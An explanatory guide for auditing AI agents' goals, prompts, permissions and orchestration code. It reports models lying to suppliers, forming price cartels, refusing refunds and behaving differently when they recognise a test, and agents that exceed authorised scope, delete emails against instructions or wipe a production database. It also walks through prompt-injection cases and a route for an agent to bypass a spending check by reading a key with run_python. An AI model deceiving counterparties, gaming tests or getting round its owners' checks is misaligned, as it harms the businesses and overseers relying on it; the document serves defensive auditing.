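Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, shows how differently models can behave under the same openly maximising prompt. Each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

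Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* includes the system prompt. The agent's main goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" within a year, and only the final balance counts. On the worksheet, the verb is "maximise", the quantity is the bank balance, and the time limit is a year. There is no end state, because no balance would be enough. The entry for asking a person is worse than "none", because the prompt explicitly rules out any additional help from the company.

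Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared three new models with earlier ones. Some of the conduct described below comes from the arena, a competitive version of the test in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
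| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods that suppliers had not charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a policy in its notes, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but considered and rejected collusion about thirty times |

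Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and not received. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

The benchmark can't establish whether the word "maximize" caused this conduct, because Andon Labs gives every model a maximising goal. There is no comparison group with a target such as "earn $5,000 and stop". The results do show that the prompt alone doesn't determine the conduct. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company and worked towards the same goal, but only Sol lied. Astra made more money, so lying wasn't necessary to do well.

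The Claude models' behaviour varied from one release to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed cartels and lied about paying refunds, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Fable 5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game, but its successor colluded in none. An auditor reading the maximising goal would have filled in the worksheet in much the same way for each of these models.

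Newer scores raise a different problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the same model in a real shop. That weakens any inference from the benchmark to a deployed agent. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, while Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed only small orders and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Andon Labs' newer *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses real businesses, but eight of those listed in early December had made zero to four sales each, and all eight were losing money.

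### Why the stated and operative goals can differ

A model's training shapes how it interprets an instruction such as "keep paper in stock". Its provider has trained it first to predict text and then to produce outputs that score well with human or automatic graders. If the graders rewarded finished tasks and never penalised wasted effort, the model might tend to keep working after a sensible employee would have stopped, even under a bounded prompt. Training can also have good effects, such as making a model honest with suppliers even though its prompt mentions only profit. Training is one plausible explanation for the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, though the benchmark can't confirm it.

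*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents in experimental scenarios. An auditor can't rule out such tendencies just because a prompt is well written.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

How often a model follows an instruction depends on the kind of instruction, what conflicts with it and the model's settings, so an auditor can't look up a single adherence rate for the model. Published results still give a sense of how much the rate varies.

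OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test closely related to boundedness, which measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting such a result for its own product, and a model that scores zero in a test may still exceed its scope in use. But the gap is large enough that changing the model could improve boundedness more than any rewording of the prompt.

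A model's settings can also affect its adherence to the system prompt. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well models that handle both images and text follow their system messages. The paper also compares four commercial models with their "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, switched on and off. Thinking improved adherence in the GPT-5.4 models across nearly all categories of instruction, but often worsened it in the Claude models. An auditor should record this setting when testing an agent, because a deployer could change it without editing the prompt.

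There is also a general reason to expect lapses, which is that models follow system prompts only implicitly. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that the prompt is text that influences the model's next word, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it. According to the paper, this may not be enough for complex prompts that combine several requirements. *SyRuP* adds a small component that scores the most likely next words by how well each fits the system prompt, then reorders them. On benchmarks, this consistently beat prompting alone, so ordinary prompting had left room for improvement.

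The rewritten restocking prompt sets clearer limits than the original, but it has about a dozen conditions where the original had three, and a model may miss one of them. It is probably best to keep the prompt short and move the numerical conditions into code where possible.

Published tests often use much simpler prompts than deployers do. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how system prompts change a model's computation, uses twenty prompts, including "You are an AI" and "Respond only in bullet points". The auditor learns more about a particular agent from a direct comparison of its prompts. The deployer sets up a copy of the restocking agent with simulated suppliers and runs it 100 times each with the old and new prompts. If the agent seeks a fourth quote in 85 runs with the old prompt and 6 with the new one, the wording has a large effect, but the agent still sometimes exceeds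 the limit of "at most three".

### Two incidents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her on trying to stop it: "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

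Yue's explanation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. When the record of a run grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, which can leave things out. If so, the instruction was no longer in the model's input, so the model did not reject it. She appears to have given the instruction in an ordinary message. It would probably have been safer in the system prompt, which a scaffold normally sends again with every call. An auditor should therefore record where each instruction is stored as well as what it contains.

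The agent had also behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called relying on that a "rookie mistake". The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. A test of whether an agent follows its instructions is much more informative if it uses as much data as the agent will handle in real use.

In the other incident, which took place in April, an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's production database (the live one its customers depend on) and the backups, according to the company's founder. The agent was running a Claude Opus model. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it needed only one call to a cloud provider, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what seems to be the same case, and reports that the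 loss was temporary and that questionable cloud infrastructure contributed to it.

Live Science quoted the agent's own confession in its headline, "I violated every principle I was given". The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. The more reliable facts are that the agent had written rules, that it held a credential powerful enough to delete everything, and that the rules did not prevent the call.

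### Whether a prompt is a control at all

Lambert, who builds AI assistants, argues that a prompt can't be a safeguard because "the control and the actor live in the same location". The model that might misbehave also interprets the rule. An instruction competes with everything the model learned in training, later messages may seem to contradict it, and compaction may remove it. Lambert would use prompts for things like style and leave enforcement to code. In Lambert's own assistant, the scaffold holds any request that could change data until the user approves it.

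Lambert believes that this kind of control would have prevented both incidents. That seems right for the emails, provided every deletion went through a tool that the hold covered. It is less certain for the database, because an agent that can run commands with a powerful credential could bypass the tools its deployer expected it to use.

However, system prompts do measurably change what models do. Kim and colleagues' method relies on this, since one of its signals is how far the system prompt shifts the model's scores for possible next words. Auditors also accept controls that sometimes fail, such as written policies for employees. A policy doesn't physically prevent anything, but employees usually behave differently at a company with a clear policy than at one without.

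Prompts also help establish who is responsible for an agent's behavior. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the algorithm for what went wrong. If a deployer's prompt includes "at the lowest possible cost" and its agent spends all night looking for cheaper paper, the deployer can hardly blame the algorithm. A deployer might also misuse a careful prompt by presenting the sentence "do not spend over $20,000" as proof that it took precautions. The auditor should then ask why the deployer didn't enforce the limit in code.

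Lambert's argument is stronger wherever a single failure would be serious. If the restocking agent exceeds its limit of "at most three suppliers" in 6 runs out of 100, the company wastes a little computing time, and the instruction is an adequate control. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for the monthly spending limit. An auditor who finds that limit only in the prompt should report that the company has no reliable control over its agent's total spending.

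## Tool permissions and credentials

An auditor can reach firmer conclusions about an agent's permissions than about its prompt. If the purchasing service rejects every order above $2,000, the restocking agent can't place a larger one, whatever goal the model pursues and however badly it misreads its instructions.

Lambert's reason for moving enforcement into code was that the model interprets the rules it is supposed to follow. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also argue for putting the check outside the trained model, because developers train agents on measurable substitutes for what they want, and agents sometimes satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

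Conclusions about permissions hold only if the auditor has found every route to the action, and the tool list usually doesn't include them all.

### Four layers

Four layers of permission limit what an agent can do, and they often disagree.

| Layer | What enforces it | What the auditor finds in the restocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools named in the configuration | The scaffold | Five tools, of which one, place_order, buys things |
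| Checks inside each tool's code | The tool | place_order refuses any order above $2,000 |
| Scope of the credentials | The outside service that accepts them | The purchasing key can submit orders of any size |
| Sandbox and network rules | The operating system and the network | run_python runs in the same environment as place_order and can connect to the purchasing service |

The agent can spend more than $2,000 on an order, although an auditor who read only the first two rows would report that it can't. The deployer has put the purchasing key that place_order needs in an environment variable, which any code in that environment can read. With a few lines of Python, the model could use run_python to read the key and send a $9,000 order straight to the purchasing service. The $2,000 check would never run, because the order would not pass through place_order.

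The auditor should assume that the agent can do whatever the outermost enforced layer allows. An inner layer restricts an action only if every route to that action passes through it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a model typically tries another approach after the scaffold denies a call. If the scaffold refused a $2,500 order, the restocking agent might look for another way to place it, though the model may never write such code.

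The deployer could run run_python in a separate sandbox that has no purchasing key and no network connection, which would make the check in place_order effective again. It could also ask the purchasing service for a key that only accepts orders up to $2,000. The second fix is stronger because it doesn't depend on the deployer's own code. Either way, the auditor should test the fix, for example by having run_python try to read the key and connect to the service.

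The outer layers also have a weakness, because they have little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that checks close to the model have more context but less power to enforce than checks close to the resource. The purchasing service receives a valid key and an order for paper, but no information about whether the office needs any. A deployer therefore needs checks at several layers, and the auditor should record what information each check has and lacks.

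### Credentials that exceed the task

The deleted production database described earlier was a failure of this kind. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token in a file on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's API. According to the AI Incident Database, someone had created the token just to manage custom web domains.

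Railway offers tokens for a single project, a workspace or a whole account, and this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. Railway's dashboard also held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted immediately. The company has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

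A review of the agent's configured tools would have missed this token, because it belonged to none of them. An auditor should look for every credential the agent's process can read, including old ones in unrelated files. The company that issued a credential can confirm what the credential permits, and that confirmation is better evidence than the deployer's description.

Excess permissions are common in ordinary software too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Auditors can't identify unused permissions from logs alone, because logs record only what an agent did.

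### Tools with no fixed reach

Most tools do one thing, but a shell (which runs any command), a browser or a code execution tool can do almost anything its environment permits. A browser can act on every website where it is already logged in. An auditor therefore learns very little from the entry "run_python" in a tool list. It's better to describe such a tool in the worksheet by what it can access, for example "can read every file and key in this environment, and connect to the purchasing service".

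The auditor can't assume that the model will avoid a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates this problem, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models do this more often after a temporary failure. If a supplier's website times out, for example, the restocking agent could switch from search_suppliers to run_python.

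The auditor should ask what the deployer uses a general-purpose tool such as run_python for. If the agent only uses it to add up prices, a calculator tool would do the same job and give the agent far less authority.

### Harmless grants that combine

Tools that look safe one at a time can be dangerous together. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tools, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of every tool the agent has loaded.

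An agent has what the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send information out. Anyone who controls part of that text may be able to make the agent fetch private data and send it away, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations.

The restocking agent has all three. It reads internal stock figures, its prompt includes supplier notes from the company wiki, and it can send email. Suppose someone adds a line to the notes asking the agent to send a supplier the current stock of every item "to speed up delivery". The agent could disclose the figures with read_inventory and send_email both working as intended, and a supplier who knew that the office was down to its last box of paper could raise the price.

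To find these combinations, the auditor can list every tool and mark whether it reads private data, brings in outside text, sends information out, spends money or runs code. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar analysis at the design stage for permissions spread across several agents, which matters here because the sub-agent has its own tools. The deployer can then eliminate a dangerous combination by removing a tool or restricting it, such as by limiting send_email to addresses inside the company.

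Combinations of tool calls are harder to control while the agent runs. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of access control and found none that limits how much an agent may infer by combining information from individually permitted calls. At best, two partly address the problem.

### Approval gates

An approval gate holds a tool call until someone accepts or rejects it. The restocking agent doesn't have one. Suppose its owner adds a gate for orders above $500. The auditor then has to check which calls the gate covers, who approves them and exactly what the approver is agreeing to.

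An approval gate inside place_order doesn't cover orders that run_python sends directly. It also misses a $1,350 order split into three of $450 if each is below the approval threshold. Some software lets users permanently allow a tool, so the auditor should look for saved approvals that have switched the gate off.

The approver may be absent or may not be a person. The restocking agent runs every hour, including at night, so the auditor should read the code to check that it refuses the order when nobody answers. In some products, another model makes part of the decision. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as combining coarse permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions.

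The approval should also apply only to the exact arguments of the call. Suppose the office manager approves 20 boxes of paper, but the scaffold records only "order approved" and prompts the model to request the purchase again. The model might now request 200 boxes or choose another supplier. The scaffold should instead save the call that the manager saw, execute it, and cancel the approval after one use. An auditor can test this by changing the quantity after approval and checking whether the scaffold requires a new approval.

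An approver who sees only "Allow this action?" has too little information to decide well. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its arguments and destination, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting the approver narrow the request. They also warn that too many requests lead people to approve mechanically, which may be visible in the logs. If the office manager accepted 400 orders in a row, each within two seconds, the approval step probably isn't working as a control.

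### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get tools from outside programs through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each program, called an MCP server, gives the scaffold the name, description and accepted inputs of every tool it offers, and the scaffold passes this information to the model. When the model calls a tool, the scaffold forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool. The server may run on the deployer's own computer or belong to another company.

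A configuration file lists the servers the scaffold uses. For each server, it typically gives the start command or web address, along with settings such as the folders the server may open and the keys it needs. An auditor can use this file to check where the tools come from, whether keys are stored in plain text, and whether a server can access a whole disk when it needs only one folder.

The file usually doesn't list the tools, because the scaffold requests them from the server when it connects. The auditor should therefore ask for a copy of the server's response and the server's version number. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), 41% of the servers in an August 2026 registry had published more than one version, so a tool can change after the review.

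Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. These labels help an auditor decide what to examine first, but a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. The Model Context Protocol post calls the labels hints and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee. The protocol doesn't guarantee that a person approves tool calls either. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the design to whoever builds the agent.

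Even a good approval gate doesn't limit what the server can access. A person approves a call based on its name and arguments, but the server process typically has all of the user's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that run on the user's own computer. The study classified 4,806 servers by purpose and found that 787 (16.4%) could handle files although their category didn't suggest it. Many of these may have a legitimate reason, such as saving their own data. Further tests confirmed 150 cases in which a tool could disclose a file outside its proper scope. The study counted a case only if a sandbox stopped the leak without breaking the tool's normal use, so the results also show that an outer layer of protection can make up for a faulty inner one.

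Servers on the public internet may be open to strangers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access to an account. Across all the servers the study confirmed, 687 tools could run shell commands without access controls. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that source code can't, in general, prove that a service accepts requests from strangers. To check, the auditor has to get the owner's permission and send the service a request without credentials.

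### Scanning the files with Agent Audit

Software can do some of this reading. Agent Audit, which Zhang and colleagues presented in March 2026, has four scanners that together apply 57 rules to Python code, stored secrets, MCP configuration files and system privileges. The MCP rules check for overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, exposed keys, missing sandboxes and missing authentication, among other faults.

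In each function, the Python scanner marks inputs that a user or model could control and follows them through the code. It reports a problem if they reach a dangerous operation, such as one that executes text as a program. It assigns the report lower confidence if the code checks or cleans the input first, and higher confidence if the function is a tool that the model can call.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, alongside two general-purpose security scanners.

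| Scanner | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 6 |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 0 |

Bandit's reported results add up to only 37 flaws, although the test contained 42. The comparison is also uneven, because ten of the 42 were in MCP configurations, where neither Bandit nor Semgrep detected any. The test supports using a specialised scanner, but it had only 22 samples, assembled by the scanner's own developers, so it can't establish how many flaws the scanner would miss in other companies' agents.

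Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. It is mainly for Python, and only searches JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns. On the restocking agent, it would probably flag run_python because it executes code that the model writes. It would be less likely to connect that finding with the purchasing key and the $2,000 check, which are in other parts of the program. The auditor has to make that connection by hand.

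### Least privilege while the agent runs

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the authority it needs for its task. This is difficult to apply to agents because the deployer often doesn't know in advance what a task will require. Some recent systems therefore decide what authority to grant while the agent runs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the model can see as authority it already holds, and argues for granting the riskiest tools only when a step requires them.

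MetaPermit, from September 2026, examines each tool call before the scaffold executes it. A language model answers five multiple-choice questions about the call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does this tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify these arguments?

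A fixed set of rules then turns the answers into a decision and refuses anything that no rule allows. In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a planted note with instructions to pay Eve instead. A payment tool serves Alice's goal, but nothing in her request justifies Eve's account as the recipient, so the rules block that payment and the agent can then pay Bob.

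Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks of this general kind against agents based on each of two models, and compared MetaPermit with two earlier defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-235B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 62.77% | 26.49% | 62.37% |
| CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.83% | 0.46% | 42.21% |
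| IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.27% | 3.14% | 41.96% |
| MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.92% | 0.00% | 50.13% |

The 0.08% comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and the agent made no harmful call. Agents also stayed more useful with MetaPermit than with the other defences, but their usefulness still fell sharply on open-ended work. On the shopping tasks, the closest to restocking, the Qwen agent completed 45% without a defence and 9% with MetaPermit.

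An auditor can't test MetaPermit once and rely on the result, as they could with the $2,000 check, because a model still answers the questions that determine MetaPermit's decision. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same decision all 20 times for 42% of the requests, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. They describe the guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the same answers always lead to the same decision, but the answers may be wrong.

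MetaPermit also takes the request as given. The restocking agent has no user, so the deployer's prompt is the closest thing to a request. MetaPermit would probably allow a search for a twentieth price quote, because the search serves the goal of "the lowest possible cost".

### Narrow permissions and broad goals

An agent's permissions are poor evidence of how ambitious its goal is. If the restocking agent lost every tool except search_suppliers, it could no longer spend money or send email, but its stated goal would be just as open-ended.

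An agent with a modest goal can need broad permissions. For example, an agent that restores a single deleted file from a backup may need access to the whole archive, because the file could be anywhere in it. The auditor should report that access as a risk even if the prompt describes a small task with a clear end, because the damage from a mistake depends on what the agent can access.

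## Tracing the orchestration code

Tool lists and credentials describe one agent at a time. The orchestration code determines how agents connect, and a connection can let one agent use another's tools indirectly, as in the two-agent email program from Wang and colleagues. An auditor has to find every such connection before judging the whole system's authority.

### Connections without function calls

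Ordinary code is fairly easy to follow because a function that uses another calls it by name. But agent programs usually depend on a framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or OpenAI's Agents SDK, which supplies ready-made parts. The developer declares which parts belong together, and the framework makes the calls while the program runs.

The email program has about 25 lines. A decorator, a short label above the web search function, registers the function as a tool the model may request. The program creates the email tool from a server's address and a setting that requires approval for every use. It then creates an operations agent with the email tool and a research agent with the search tool. The research agent also has a list of agents it may hand over to, which includes the operations agent. The last lines start the research agent and attach a database through which the two agents share memory.

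No line in this program calls the email tool, so an auditor who searched for such a call might mistake the tool for leftover code. The hand-over is just as easy to miss because it is one item in a list.

*Agents as Software* (2026) argues for checking prompts, tool definitions, policies and workflow structure against one another before an agent runs. For example, if a prompt instructs the agent to ask a person about large orders, an auditor can check whether the workflow has a step where a person could answer.

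### How AgentFlow maps a program

AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, finds these connections automatically and represents them as a graph. The graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and packaged skills), memory, and control policies such as approval rules. AgentFlow builds it in four steps:

1. It searches the source code for 143 constructs that five frameworks use to declare agents, tools, hand-overs and so on.
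2. It traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's tool list contains send_email, AgentFlow finds the line that created the tool, including the approval setting.
3. It converts what it has found into simple facts, such as "the operations agent may call the email tool" and "an approval policy guards the email tool".
4. It connects the facts within each agent, and then across agents.

The result is three graphs that share the same nodes.

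| Graph | What a connection means | Examples from the email program |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Two parts belong together in the configuration | Operations agent and email tool; approval policy and email tool |
| Control flow | An agent may start a tool or another agent, perhaps subject to a policy | Research agent → operations agent → approval policy → email tool |
| Data flow | Information may pass from one part to another | Research agent's prompt → research agent → operations agent → email tool |

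Data can also flow through memory. If one agent writes to a database and another reads from it, AgentFlow connects the two even if neither hands over to the other.

An auditor can then query the graphs to produce an agent bill of materials, an inventory of an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and sub-agents that also shows how they connect. It is named after the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program. To build the inventory, AgentFlow starts at each agent in the component graph and lists everything that agent can reach. This helps an auditor check goals as well as tools, because a complete list of prompts includes any sub-agent prompt that contains an open-ended instruction.

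Another query looks for sensitive tools that a prompt can influence. AgentFlow reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a tool *c* if three conditions hold:

- Data can flow from *p* to *a*, possibly through other agents or memory.
- Control can pass from *a* to *c*.
- *a* supplies the arguments for *c*.

In the email program, *p* could be the research agent's prompt, *a* the operations agent and *c* the email tool. A route that passes through a control policy also counts under the definition, so this program meets all three conditions even though someone has to approve every email.

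### What AgentFlow found

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. It reported a prompt-to-tool risk in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. The most common risk was sending data outside the program (129 projects), followed by file access (74), database queries (42), and running commands or code (41). Some projects had more than one type of risk.

They then checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that the path existed in 98. They judged 73 of these to be real vulnerabilities. In the other 25, the path ended in something they considered too harmless to count, such as reading a local file or using a restricted calculator. An auditor may want to keep some of the harmless ones, since reading a local file matters much more if the agent can also send email.

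Wang and colleagues also compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools on 60 projects.

| Tool | Projects analysed | Median nodes per project | Median connections per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |

These figures count everything each tool returned, whether or not it was correct. Even so, the difference in connections is striking, and it recurs in a comparison of bills of materials on 100 projects. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 components, mostly models and software packages, but no relationships between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. The restocking agent's auditor could learn from an inventory without relationships that a purchasing tool exists, but not which agent can use it.

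AgentFlow takes a median of 14 seconds per project, so auditors can rerun it after every change to the code. But it only covers Python programs built on five frameworks. It excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents assembled in low-code services such as Dify. It also works less well when a company has written its own agent loop, because the code lacks the framework declarations that AgentFlow recognises. Auditors then have to draw the graph by hand.

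### What a path proves

The model decides during the run whether to hand over or call a tool, so AgentFlow includes every path the code permits. Program analysts call this over-approximation, because the program will not follow all of those paths.

So if the graph is complete and has no path from a supplier's text to a payment tool, the supplier can't influence a payment through this program, whatever the model outputs.

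The finding depends on the accuracy of the graph. When Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report from AgentFlow, they found nine risks that it had missed. The main causes were custom command wrappers, tools that the program attaches while it runs, and unusual orchestration code. An auditor who finds any of these should trace that part of the program by hand before relying on a "no path" result.

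The presence of a path is weaker evidence, because the model may never take it or something along the way may make it safe. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that contain the same operation for running a command. One passes the model's input to the command unchanged, another first overwrites the input with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that only looks for the dangerous operation would treat all three alike.

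Cui's analysis program found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent code. It found evidence that an input could influence the operation in 41% of cases and signs of a protective check in 13%. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours by running the code. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and protective checks stopped the other 20 from qualifying as vulnerabilities. The 22 come from a separate pilot group, so the proportion may not hold for the rest, but an auditor still shouldn't report every path from an input to a sensitive operation as a fault.

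### Rice's theorem

One mathematical reason analysts settle for approximations is Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under the theorem, if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no automatic method can answer it correctly for every possible program. "Does this program ever send an email?" is such a question, whereas "Does the file contain the word email?" is about the program's text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

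The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent an auditor from answering the question about a particular one. Anyone who can read a few lines of Python can establish that place_order never submits a $2,500 order, even if other programs are too tangled to analyze.

Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a set of lecture slides, names restricted systems and conservative approximations as two practical ways to analyze programs despite Rice's theorem. AgentFlow uses both. Its graph is finite, so a computer can always determine whether a path connects two nodes, and it is conservative because it allows for any choice the model might make.

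An auditor can do the same without special software. The auditor assumes that the model might request any tool with any arguments, rather than trying to predict what it will do, and asks how the scaffold would handle each request. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, that question often has a definite answer.

### The restocking agent's negotiator

The file for the restocking agent's negotiator looks unremarkable. It lists only two tools, send_email and run_python, and none for buying things or reading the inventory.

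A negotiator needs to read suppliers' replies, but neither agent has a tool for reading email. The replies must therefore arrive some other way. Suppose the auditor searches the orchestration code and finds a function that checks a mailbox and adds new messages to the negotiator's conversation. The auditor can now list the connections:

| Connection | Where the auditor finds it | What can pass along it |
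|---|---|---|
| Main agent → negotiator | The main agent's list of sub-agents | The item and quantity, and anything else the model includes, such as stock levels |
| Supplier → negotiator | The mailbox function | Any text the supplier writes |
| Negotiator → run_python | The negotiator's tool list | Code that the model writes |
| run_python → purchasing service | Environment settings and network rules | Orders of any size, using the purchasing key |
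| Negotiator → main agent | The code that returns the negotiator's result | Prices, terms and the supplier's claims |

No single agent's file shows the risk. The main agent can buy things, but place_order refuses anything above $2,000. The negotiator receives messages from outsiders but has no tool for buying. When the agents run together, a supplier's email can reach a model that can run code in an environment containing the purchasing key. Someone outside the company can therefore influence an order of any size.

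Taking run_python away from the negotiator isn't enough, because the negotiator returns its result to the main agent, which also has run_python. A supplier's text can still reach the purchasing key through the main agent. The sandbox suggested earlier, which gives run_python no key or network connection, would block the route through either agent.

A supplier's text could still influence place_order. The connection serves a legitimate purpose, since the main agent needs to know what price the negotiator obtained, but the deployer could narrow it by having the scaffold return only a supplier number, a price and a delivery date instead of free text, and reject anything else. The $2,000 cap would still apply to each order.

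AgentFlow would probably find only part of this. It would connect the negotiator to run_python if the deployer had used a supported framework. But none of its six node types represents a credential, so it would miss the connection from run_python to the purchasing service. It might also miss the mailbox function, which is ordinary code. An auditor who uses such a tool should add credentials, shared environments and incoming messages to the graph before relying on any "no path" result. Finding a loop in the graph also doesn't establish that the loop stops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that existing tools don't specifically check whether a repeated path has an effective bound.

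### Adding what happened during a run

A graph of the code shows what an agent could do. After an incident, or in an audit that covers several months, the auditor also needs to know which paths the agent took. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a graph for this purpose called Agent-BOM, though it contains much more than a bill of materials.

Agent-BOM has two layers. The static layer contains agents, code, models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The run-time layer contains the outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations from a particular run. Connections between the layers record, for example, which tool an action used. Each part can also carry security information, such as how trustworthy a source is or whether a user confirmed an action.

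An audit rule in Agent-BOM specifies where to start, what to trace backwards, what to trace forwards, and which conditions amount to a violation. Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each agent risk on a list published by OWASP, a security organisation. They tested the rules by adding a plugin to OpenClaw and staging four attacks.

In one of the attacks, someone sends the agent a message that disguises a command to delete its workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent stores the command in long-term memory, retrieves it in a later session and runs it. The rule for tool misuse starts at the tool call, traces the command back through memory to the original message, and traces forward to the missing files. Reading the code could establish that a message can lead to a command through memory, and Agent-BOM adds evidence that this particular message led to the deletion.

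For the restocking agent, a similar record could show which supplier's email was in the negotiator's context shortly before an unusually large order. That would be far more useful than a log of the order alone.

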